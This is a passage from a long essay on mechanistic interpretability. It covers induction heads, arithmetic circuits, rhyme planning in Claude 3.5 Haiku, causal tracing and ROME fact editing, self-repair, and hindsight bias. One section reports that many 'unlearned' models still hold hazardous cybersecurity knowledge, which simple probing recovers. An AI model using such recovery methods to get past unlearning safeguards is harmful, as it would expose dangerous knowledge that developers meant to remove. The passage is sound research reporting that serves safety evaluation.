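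Because two things that change together may have a common cause, the team altered the model design so that a single head could also use information about the preceding token. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The team had no removal experiments for its largest models and described the evidence there as correlational.

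The team was surprised that the improvement was so abrupt and about equally large in models of very different sizes. It was much easier to foresee that a language model would learn to copy repeated phrases, since text is full of repeated names.

The broader proposal has fared less well, mainly because many researchers use "in-context learning" differently, to mean few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested few-shot learning in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate.

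Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads did little more harm than removing heads at random. On Olsson's measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function vector heads in all but the smallest models, though the gap shrank as models grew. Many function vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. Induction heads are real and widespread, but they aren't the main way larger models learn a task from examples.

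### How much does a clean story explain?

An attention head can carry out induction and do many other things as well. Nanda debated how much this matters with Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, two AI safety researchers, in the 2023 dialogue. To put a number on it, one can replace a head with code that does only what the explanation describes:

share explained = (*L*(removed) − *L*(code)) / (*L*(removed) − *L*(intact))

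Each *L* is the model's loss, and "removed" means replacing the head's output with its average. If the loss is 3.000 with the head intact, 3.100 with it removed and 3.085 with the code in its place, the explanation accounts for 15% of the head's contribution.

One participant guessed that code doing strict induction would explain 10–20% of the heads' behaviour, and another said this fitted their team's experiments. A sceptic put the share below 1% on a stricter measure and denied that induction heads exist, if the term means heads that induction explains well. Nanda had not expected the heads to do only strict induction. He pointed to variants, such as matching a longer stretch of text or choosing between two earlier continuations. The low figure is evidence against the claim that these heads do only induction, but it doesn't rule out that they do some.

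Nanda's best example of a nearly complete explanation was a head in GPT-2 Small. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that it mostly prevents inappropriate repetition. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because that word has just appeared. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. This also explained why earlier studies had found heads that lowered the score of the right answer, because the right answer in those tests happened to be a repeated word.

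To measure how much this explained, the team deleted everything the head did except lower the scores of words that the model was already predicting and that had appeared before. This preserved 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. The figure depends heavily on the choice of measure:

| Test | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Change in the predicted probabilities | 77% |
| Average change in loss | 82% |
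| Size of the change in loss, whether up or down | 45% |
| Stricter account of where the head attends | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted corrections added | 61% |

In the dialogue, Nanda gave 30–40% for a stricter version. The stricter tests check whether the head's attention depends only on the model's current prediction, as in the simple explanation, and it evidently depends on other information too.

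The 77% also has to be compared with a baseline. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same deletions to other heads in the last three layers, the deletions often preserved more than 50% of the effect, even though most of those heads don't suppress copying. The head they had explained scored highest, so the test distinguished it from the others, but a large part of the 77% doesn't depend on the explanation being right.

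An explanation that accounts for a very high percentage of a strong model's performance may still leave out what makes it better than weaker models, a problem that also affects sparse autoencoders. Suppose a program that predicts words only from how common they are has a loss of 7.0, an older language model 2.1 and a newer one 2.0. An explanation of the newer model with a loss of 2.1 would account for 4.9 of the 5.0 points by which that model beats the program, or 98%, but would perform no better than the older model. The missing 2% could contain everything that makes the newer model more capable, including whatever makes it more dangerous. For this reason, Greenblatt suggested that explanations of large models need to reach about 99%.

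Nanda found this compelling but did not think 99% was necessary. He thought a stronger model gets a few crucial things right that the weaker one gets wrong, rather than being slightly better at every word, and that researchers could study those things directly. The participants discussed testing this idea by choosing a task that only the larger model can do and checking whether an explanation preserves 80% of its advantage over the smaller one. This would be much more informative than a percentage for ordinary text, because grammar and common phrases would no longer inflate the score. Nanda also noted that the disturbance from ablation itself may cause some of the unexplained loss.

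### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic among many other tasks, which allows a direct comparison with the modular addition networks. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced arithmetic in several language models to what they called a "bag of heuristics". They found neurons that respond to simple patterns, such as a number falling within a certain range, and raise the scores of the answers that fit. No single neuron computes the sum, but the right answer gets the highest score because many neurons raise it at once.

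In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They proposed that the models add using a version of the Clock algorithm, and supported this with interventions on the helix. They did not establish exactly how the models combine the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum.

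These two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels. A neuron that responds to numbers ending in 5 follows a wave that repeats every 10, and one that responds to numbers between 150 and 180 follows a much longer wave. The bag of rules that one team describes could be how the neurons carry out the trigonometry that the other describes. The remaining disagreement is whether the rules fit together as systematically as an algorithm would require. Testing unusual numbers would help settle this, because a collection of separate rules should have gaps.

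Anthropic researchers found a similar split in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, in the study that also reported planning in verse. To add 36 and 59, the model used parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92, and another computed the last digit, 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

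Few people would have predicted this method from the way people add on paper, but it suits a network that can do many rough calculations at once and few in sequence. It also resembles the method in the modular addition networks, because each path narrows the possible answers and the paths together determine the result. The language model's paths are less alike, since one estimates the sum's rough size and another computes its last digit.

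### Two analysts, two circuits

All these findings rely on the assumption that a careful researcher who repeated the analysis would find much the same circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested this assumption on a standard task. GPT-2 Small reads a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and Mary then hands a drink to someone, and it should supply the name "John". Automated methods for finding the connections responsible require many choices, such as how to remove a connection and how to measure the effect.

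Mahale took every option from published software, fixed the analysis plan in advance, and ran 15,840 combinations. About half produced no circuit under the plan's rules. He summarised each of the remaining circuits in a short standard statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Two analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common in the late layers.

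Much of this disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and considered only their location, 27% of pairs still disagreed. Pairs of analysts would disagree at the same rate if 84% of analysts named the early layers and 16% named the late ones. Among random circuits of the same sizes, 38% of pairs disagreed, so the methods find something real, but they beat chance by less than one would hope for such a well-studied behaviour.

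Given this result, a claim such as "the model does this in its late layers" needs support from several methods before anyone relies on it. GPT-2 may still have a definite mechanism for the task, since networks often have backup routes and different methods may pick out different ones. The result also doesn't undermine the findings on induction heads, which rest on a behaviour that researchers can test directly in each head. The study covers one small model and one task, so the rate for larger models is unknown.

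### Which view the evidence favours

The evidence clearly favours the view that small networks learn compact algorithms when they train for a long time on one exact rule. In modular addition, a formula with five frequencies predicts the network's scores better than anyone had reason to expect, even on inputs the network never saw in training. Except in the case of non-circular networks, which researchers understand less well, the remaining disputes are about which compact algorithm a given network uses.

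These successes are weaker evidence about other tasks, because researchers chose modular addition partly for its neat solution. No one knows a short formula for choosing the next word in a conversation, and there may not be one. A network that learned to choose the next word perfectly could still need an enormous number of separate rules.

Language models fall between the two views. Induction heads and arithmetic neurons would be very unlikely in a complete tangle, and induction heads recur in models of many sizes. But the simple descriptions leave out much of what these parts do, and the models seem to get many answers by adding up partial rules. The same is true of Othello-GPT, even though it was trained on a single game with exact rules. Someone who started out equally confident in both views should now expect a large language model to have readable parts, but doubt that a short algorithm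 describes the whole model.

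## Planning ahead in rhyming verse

The Anthropic team that traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku also studied how the model writes rhymes. Because a language model produces one word at a time, the researchers expected Haiku to write most of a line without regard to its ending and choose a rhyme only at the last word. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) says they began the study intending to show that Haiku didn't plan ahead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Haiku plans rhymes in advance.

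The researchers' account of what they expected is fairly credible, because hindsight bias usually makes people believe they had predicted a result. But they published the account only after they had the result, without saying how confident any of them had been, and an overturned expectation makes a better story. They acknowledge that they did not preregister their hypotheses.

### How an attribution graph works

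The team's method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which on one prompt. It has four steps:

1. The researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP blocks. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts the blocks' output. The one for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They run a prompt, copy Haiku's attention patterns and add correction terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. With these held fixed, a feature's direct influence on a later feature is its activation multiplied by a constant. The researchers can then trace influences backwards from the output word.
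3. They drop the weak connections, group features with similar meanings by hand and label the groups.
4. They suppress or activate a group of features in Haiku itself and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the imitation, which may work differently from Haiku. The team chose its labels and groups before measuring the effects of these interventions.

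The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published case studies are successes, so they don't show how common the mechanisms are.

### Rabbit, habit and green

The prompt contained the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", for Haiku to complete. Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second line.

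The graph showed important features on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". If Haiku had improvised, the features for rhyme and meaning should have come together at the last word.

When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku ended the line with "a powerful habit". The words before the ending changed too. In the original run, the "rabbit" features had supported features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like", but without them Haiku wrote a line with no comparison. The researchers could also make Haiku end a line with "green", which didn't rhyme, by inserting a "green" feature from another poem. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect.

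The team then inserted "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, inserting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". A feature that affected only the last word would not have produced "meadow's" earlier in the line. Some other successes were clumsier, such as a line about a chatbot "who tried to be helpful and green".

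The 70% measures how often researchers could impose an ending, not how often Haiku plans one. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, Haiku may have produced the rhyme without planning it, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

### Declining by default

Anthropic also called a result about unknown people counterintuitive. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised that it could find no record of such a person. In the graph, declining was the default, because the features for being unable to answer received input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant. One might instead expect the model to detect that it doesn't know the answer and then decline. When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known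 answers suppressed the default, and Haiku answered.

Activating the known-answer features in the question about Batkin made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes led to uncertain replies. However, activating the features for unknown names did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

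The mechanism may explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Several features for known names and answers were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline. Apparently the familiar name had switched off its default of declining to answer, even though the model didn't know the answer.

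This arrangement is understandable because the number of unfamiliar names is unlimited, so it is easier for a network to recognise the familiar ones and treat everyone else as unknown. The default also depends on the chat format. When the team gave Haiku only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "pickleball". Ferrando and colleagues had already used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities and shown that these features influence refusals. The new finding was how such features connect to one another.

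### What a reader could have expected

By 2025, researchers knew that a model's activations contain information about words several steps ahead. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) took the activations for one token in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and inserted them into an unrelated prompt. With a prompt trained for this purpose, they recovered the token after the next one more than 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a baseline that used only word-pair frequencies. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the activations that predict "New" also contain information about "York".

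Accuracy was 95% where GPT-J was most confident of its next word and 26% where it was least confident, so fixed phrases may account for much of the result. Information about a later word is also not necessarily a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a probe could predict the later outputs of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though the task requires no planning. They count a representation as planning only if it causes the later word and also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to it.

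*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why activations might contain information about future tokens. In "pre-caching", the network computes something because it will help predict later tokens, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. In the "breadcrumbs" explanation, whatever helps predict the next token happens to help with later ones too.

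Training does reward pre-caching. It minimises the total loss over all positions in a text, and later positions read from earlier ones through attention. The signal that adjusts the computation at position *i* is therefore a sum:

effect on loss at *i* + effect on loss at *i* + 1 + effect on loss at *i* + 2 + …

Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models using only the first term and compared them with ordinary models on an artificial task. The correct answer was usually the current number but sometimes a sum of sines of the previous ten numbers. The ordinary network learned to compute each sine as the number arrived, before it was clear whether the sine would be needed. When the sum was the correct answer on three in ten steps, the ordinary network's normalised loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

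On ordinary text, a myopic version of GPT-2 did almost as well as a standard one. Its loss was 3.40, compared with 3.28 for the standard model and 5.33 for one with no access to earlier tokens, so it kept about 94% of the benefit of using earlier text. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. But *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2, features useful for the present token contributed more to predicting later tokens than pre-cached features did.

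Rhyme gives a model a reason to plan ahead even if it is scored only on predicting the next token. Human poets choose the middle of a line with its ending in mind, so a model that guesses the ending early can predict the middle better. If a poet plans to end a line with "rabbit", the words "like a" become more likely. Similarly, a model can't reliably choose between "a" and "an" without some idea of the next word.

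There were also reasons to doubt that models would plan ahead. Hanna and Ameisen point out that during initial training a model always receives the correct earlier words, so it never has to finish a line that it began badly. Learning to work backwards from an ending is hard, and a network may first use up simpler ways of reducing its loss. How far ahead a model prepares seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on text from an artificial grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths prepared further ahead.

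Given this evidence, finding some planning in a model as capable as Haiku should have been mildly surprising. The results from small models made it reasonable to guess that Haiku would improvise, but not with much confidence.

### Other models, other answers

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. It finished with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the team found no sign of planning. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. The same model did plan in some programming tasks, though it improvised in others. In one task where it planned, it wrote a comma because it was going to specify which column to sort by, and suppressing the feature for the column number made it close the bracket instead.

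Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, drew the more general conclusion that planning is universal, based on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used the steering method that Arditi's team had applied to refusal, which is much simpler than attribution graphs. To change a rhyme from "-ick" to "-ain", for example, they steered at the end of a new first line with the difference of means between lines with those endings. This changed the rhyme in every model.

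In most of the models, however, changing the activations worked only at the last word of the first line. Changing them there is much like changing the word in the prompt, and a model that looked back at that word only when it needed a rhyme would respond in the same way. Success at that position therefore doesn't distinguish planning from improvisation.

In a separate, more informative test, Maar and colleagues took the second lines that the models had written, deleted the first line and the final word, and had each model fill in the ending. For example, they tested whether a model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" would add "trick". All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. When the team had steered a line towards a new rhyme, the models produced that rhyme about as often as they produced the original rhyme for unsteered lines, so the middle of the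 steered line had changed to suit its new ending.

Hanna and Ameisen, the latter of whom had worked on the Haiku study, found less planning in couplets, even though they studied Qwen3 models, a family that Maar's team also tested. In the larger models, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, a respectable rate for models that normally rhymed only about 60% of the time. But the new second lines made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original second lines did. This test kept the first line in place, which may have hidden a small contribution from the second line's middle words.

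The two results are compatible if these models plan over a few words rather than a whole line. In the largest Qwen3 model they traced, Hanna and Ameisen sometimes saw a feature for "night" just before the phrase "in the night". In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carried the rhyme forward and mostly affected words near the end of the line. The evidence on how models choose between "a" and "an" also concerns short distances. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, features for "accountant" helped produce "an", while the two smallest models always chose "a".

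Ma and Rui (2026) tested in *Where's the Plan?* whether other models use the line break as Haiku does. In many models, linear probes could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break. They then replaced the activations at one token with those from a prompt whose first line ended with a different rhyme, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the other prompt's first line when they replaced the activations at every layer.

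| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the information at the line break. Five attention heads carried most of it there from the rhyme word. Size alone can't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large. Maar and colleagues had also found that steering at the line break worked in Gemma 3 27B and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. Even in these models, the line break might hold only the sound of the rhyme, and the model might choose the word later, whereas Lindsey's team had evidence of specific words at the line break.

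### Seeing a plan and changing it

The more surprising part of the Haiku study was that researchers could see a plan and change it. They found features for individual words at a single token, and could replace one to get a different line. The argument from training implies that preparation is useful, but not that people will be able to read it. Haiku could have spread its preparation over many tokens, or used features that people couldn't interpret. Later studies make Haiku's use of the line break look more unusual, since most of the models tested don't use it this way.

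Lindsey and colleagues argue that such discoveries show the value of exploring a model without a fixed hypothesis, because guessing the right mechanism is often the hardest step. The poetry study is a weak example of this, since the team was already considering planning as the alternative to improvisation. The exact location would have been harder to guess, but the team acknowledges that researchers can find it by automatically testing every token and layer. Ma and Rui searched this way across several token positions, using only five pairs of prompts.

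## Where facts are stored and whether that helps to edit them

In 2022 a team found a site where a model likely stores facts, and rewrote facts by editing that site. A year later, another team showed that editing it worked about as well for facts that seemed to be stored elsewhere. This is surprising because in the Haiku study, finding where the model held its planned rhyme told the researchers where to intervene, and it seems natural to expect the same of facts.

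### Tracing a fact through the network

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input lists for "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
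3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite the activations at one token and one layer with the saved ones.

The effect of the restored state is the probability it brings back:

effect = P(Seattle, restored run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

The researchers repeat the third run for every token and layer. Ablation tests whether a part of the model is necessary, while causal tracing tests whether restoring one part is enough to recover the answer.

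Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the last token's activations in the last layers had a strong effect, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them. But restoring a single state in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered up to 8.7 points. Meng's team called this early site a new discovery. Restoring MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

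The role of the MLP blocks was more predictable, because in 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues had already described these blocks as memories that recognise a pattern in their input and return something associated with it. The tracing results added that the model seems to look up facts about the Space Needle as soon as it has processed the name, before it reaches the words that show which fact is needed.

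### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Meng's team then tried to rewrite facts at the early site, with a method they named ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It changes one matrix *W* in one middle MLP block, the matrix that turns the block's neuron activations into its output. The activations at the end of "Eiffel Tower" serve as a key *k*, and the output *Wk* carries what the block recalls about the tower. The researchers search for a new output *v* that makes the model answer "Rome" while changing its general description of the tower as little as possible. If *k* has length 1, the simplest edit that produces *v* is

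*W′* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*) *k*ᵀ

For another subject with key *q*, the output becomes

*W′q* = *Wq* + (*k* · *q*)(*v* − *Wk*)

A landmark whose key has an overlap of 0.1 with the tower's therefore receives a tenth of the change. ROME's full formula also uses statistics from Wikipedia text to reduce such side effects.

The edit taught GPT-J more than a single new sentence. Meng and colleagues show on their project page that the edited model treated the tower as being in Rome when a prompt asked about travelling there from Berlin, and that it suggested sights in Rome as nearby attractions.

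The team tested GPT-2 XL on 7,500 false facts of this kind. The false answer became more likely than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects whose facts should have stayed the same, the true answer was more likely 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Edits did not carry over to the reverse statement. For example, changing the model's answer about the Space Needle doesn't change which landmark it gives for Seattle.

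Averaged over many facts, edits to the middle layers that tracing had highlighted also carried over best to new wordings. This agreement made it seem that tracing had found the right place to edit.

### Testing one fact at a time

Facts can differ widely in where tracing locates them, which an average can hide. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly. ROME and a related method normally edit somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If an edit works best where the fact is stored, these facts should have been harder to change in the usual layers.

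The team edited every fact at each of nine layers and scored how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved:

score = (P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

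This first test is less decisive than it looks because ROME's edits nearly always succeeded. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation within a layer that tracing could explain. But Hase's team got similar results with three other editing procedures, and with scores for new wordings and for similar subjects, so ROME's near-perfect scores can't fully explain the result.

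They also tried tasks that seemed closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing was still almost useless for choosing which layer to edit, even though knowing where a fact is should help with erasing it. It helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite the same noise that tracing uses, but even then it explained only about 3% more of the variation in editing success.

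Hase and colleagues called the result surprising, and most readers in 2022 would probably have agreed. But Meng's team had already conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. Someone who took that conjecture seriously would have expected edits to work in many layers, though they might have expected slightly better results in the layers where tracing found the fact.

### Why carrying a fact differs from being the place to change it

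Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a later layer receives a running total. Suppose three layers contribute 1, 4 and 1 points to the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome". Tracing would pick the second layer, because restoring it brings back the most. To turn the total of 6 into −4, an edit has to subtract 10 points, which it can do in any of the three layers. For example, it could change the first layer's contribution from 1 to −9, even though that layer originally carried little of the fact.

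Real layers are less interchangeable than this, since later layers depend on the output of earlier ones. Meng's team cited evidence that swapping adjacent layers hardly changes a model's behaviour, but Hase's team pointed out that swapping arbitrary layers does great damage. The sum still explains how a strong edit in one layer can override information built up across several others. Hase's team proposed that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so.

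Causal tracing shows which activations carry the information during a run, but an editor needs to know where changing the weights will have the desired effect with few side effects. These places can overlap. Tracing identified the last token of the subject, and edits work better on average when they target that token.

Many studies have tested a claim about where a fact is stored by editing the model at that location. If edits succeed nearly everywhere, a successful edit there is weak evidence for the claim, because it would be about as likely if the claim were false. A better test would also edit other locations and check whether those edits work less well.

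### Later layers that compensate

Ablation has its own difficulty locating facts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the importance of each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model in two ways. They measured how much the layer's own output raised the score of the model's answer, and how much the score fell when they replaced that output with the layer's output on a different prompt.

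The team expected the second number to be at least as large as the first, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. The second number was smaller for most prompts and layers. When they removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less.

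In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the loss. Removing a layer that adds 2 points to the answer's score may then lower the score by only 0.6 points, so ablation understates the layer's contribution by more than two thirds. It is also hard to say where the model stores a fact if one layer normally supplies it and another supplies it when the first is removed.

In 2022, researchers found backup attention heads in GPT-2 Small, which take over when other heads are disabled. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout, which rules this out as a general explanation. They were puzzled that a network would use capacity to compensate for damage that doesn't occur in normal use.

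*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes self-repair look less like a special response to damage. It compared what neighbouring layers write during ordinary runs. In five of seven families of open models, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two contributions. If the two are equal in length, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. Layers further apart did not show this pattern.

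The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger as training continued, so the design of transformers doesn't produce it automatically. When the team changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Removing a layer therefore also removes some of the later correction, so the output loses less than the layer contributed. This may explain part of self-repair, but not cases where a later layer takes over the removed layer's work. It also can't apply to every model, because GPT-2, where researchers first saw backup heads, doesn't show the pattern.

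### How many neurons it takes to break a fact

Layers are large, so a fact could still depend on a handful of neurons within them. In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap, who had found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, tested this by switching off neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. For 15 of the 18 facts tested, they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model get the fact wrong, according to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

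A count of 273 is high if one expected a single neuron per fact, but it is only about 0.06% of the model's MLP neurons. Self-repair may also inflate the count, because researchers may have to disable backup neurons as well as those the model normally uses to recall the fact.

The neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. When the researchers intervened on the neurons involved in naming Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. The intervention had apparently removed what distinguished the two writers and left much of what they share. Shone and Dunlap suggest that some false answers may arise this way, when a model lacks one piece of knowledge and gives an answer that fits the rest.

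### Knowledge that only seems to be gone

The gap between what a model stores and what it outputs matters most for "unlearning", which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training. Developers often test unlearning with multiple-choice questions. If accuracy falls to chance, which is 25% on questions with four options, the knowledge seems to be gone.

In their companion post, Shone and Dunlap examined published models that had been made to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers, instead of asking it for a letter from A to D. According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had known the answers to before unlearning. Guessing would be right on about a quarter of them.

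Most of the methods therefore appear to hide knowledge rather than remove it. Some seem to disrupt the model's computation whenever the text concerns cybersecurity, and others suppress the answer shortly before the output. For the remaining nine models, a low score on both tests would not prove the knowledge is gone, since a third test might reveal it.

Specialists had reason to expect this. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger had brought accuracy on supposedly unlearned facts back to 88% of its level before unlearning. The new study added evidence from inside the models about how the hiding works. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Ayush Gupta, Hima Varshini Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate Microsoft study in which models seemed on standard tests to have forgotten information but revealed it when asked different questions. The recovery rate reached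 84.3% in some tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

Models can also fail to recall stored facts that nobody has tried to remove. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) describes research from Google and the Technion in which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the tested facts but often failed to recall them without extra reasoning. So a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, whether or not anyone has tried to remove it.

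### What a believer in distributed storage would have predicted

Someone who accepted the 1986 arguments of Hinton and Smolensky would have expected each fact to involve many neurons, and most facts to survive the loss of a few neurons. The counts from Llama fit that prediction well. That person would also have doubted that tracing could find a single place where a fact is stored.

They would have had less reason to expect that changing one matrix in one layer could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in another city and change its answers about travel directions and nearby sights to match. Their view also didn't imply the near-zero correlation between how much of a fact a layer stores and how well editing that layer works. Someone who thinks a fact is spread unevenly over the layers would still guess that the layers with the largest share are the best ones to edit.

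Self-repair is a stronger claim than distributed storage. If a network only keeps several copies of a fact, removing one doesn't change what the others contribute. McGrath's team saw later layers change their contributions in response to the loss.

Distributed storage also doesn't imply that the individual neurons will make sense. A fact could be a pattern over 200 neurons, each meaningless on its own, and many researchers in 2023 would have expected that. Most of the neurons involved turned out to represent related concepts, which is the part of the 2026 result those researchers would have been least likely to predict.

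## Predictions written down before the results

Most statements about what the field expected were made by people who already knew the results, including any attempt now to work out what a believer in distributed storage would have predicted. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Nanda described how much structure he might have expected in language models "a priori", but he was speaking in 2023, after he had seen induction heads. Forecasts recorded before the results can't be influenced by them, but interpretability has only a handful of these.

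### What people think they would have known

The essay *Hindsight bias* describes a 1975 experiment in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome changes people's judgement of how likely it was. Five groups of students read the same account of a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. The conflict could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Four groups were each told that a different one of these outcomes had really happened, and the fifth was not told the outcome. All the students then said what probability they would have given each outcome.

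Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) reports that people gave a higher probability to an outcome when they had been told it happened, even if the report was false. Being told the outcome also changed which details of the account they considered relevant. In a second experiment, people who knew an outcome overestimated the probability they would have given it without that knowledge.

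Knowing a result changes which earlier arguments seem relevant, which matters for interpretability because the literature usually contains arguments on both sides. Someone who has just read about a neuron that responds to both cats and cars will remember that Hinton argued for shared units in 1986, but may forget the equally reasonable argument that activation functions favour one concept per neuron.

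Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures, one of them a preregistered study from 2025. Other experiments find the bias. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022), people gave the actual outcome an average probability of 60.7% in hindsight and 49.5% in foresight. That difference lowers the outcome's surprise from 1.01 bits to 0.72. People who had first answered in hindsight lowered their estimates by about ten points when the instructions then asked for foresight, so the bias may be partly correctable.

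According to *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, hindsight bias can make people misremember their earlier judgement, feel that the outcome was inevitable, or feel that they could have foreseen it, and each effect can occur without the others. A written forecast directly corrects only the misremembering. A researcher who gave a result a 20% chance can reread that forecast and still feel that the result was inevitable.

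In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld showed readers their own hindsight bias in a review of a large study of American soldiers in the Second World War. He listed the opposite of several of its findings as if they were the real ones, and explained briefly why each was obvious. For example, he wrote that soldiers from the countryside were in better spirits than those from cities because they were used to hardship, and that Southerners coped better than Northerners with the heat of the Pacific islands because they were used to hot weather. He then told readers that the study had found the reverse in every case, and pointed out that they would have called the real findings obvious too if he had listed those first.

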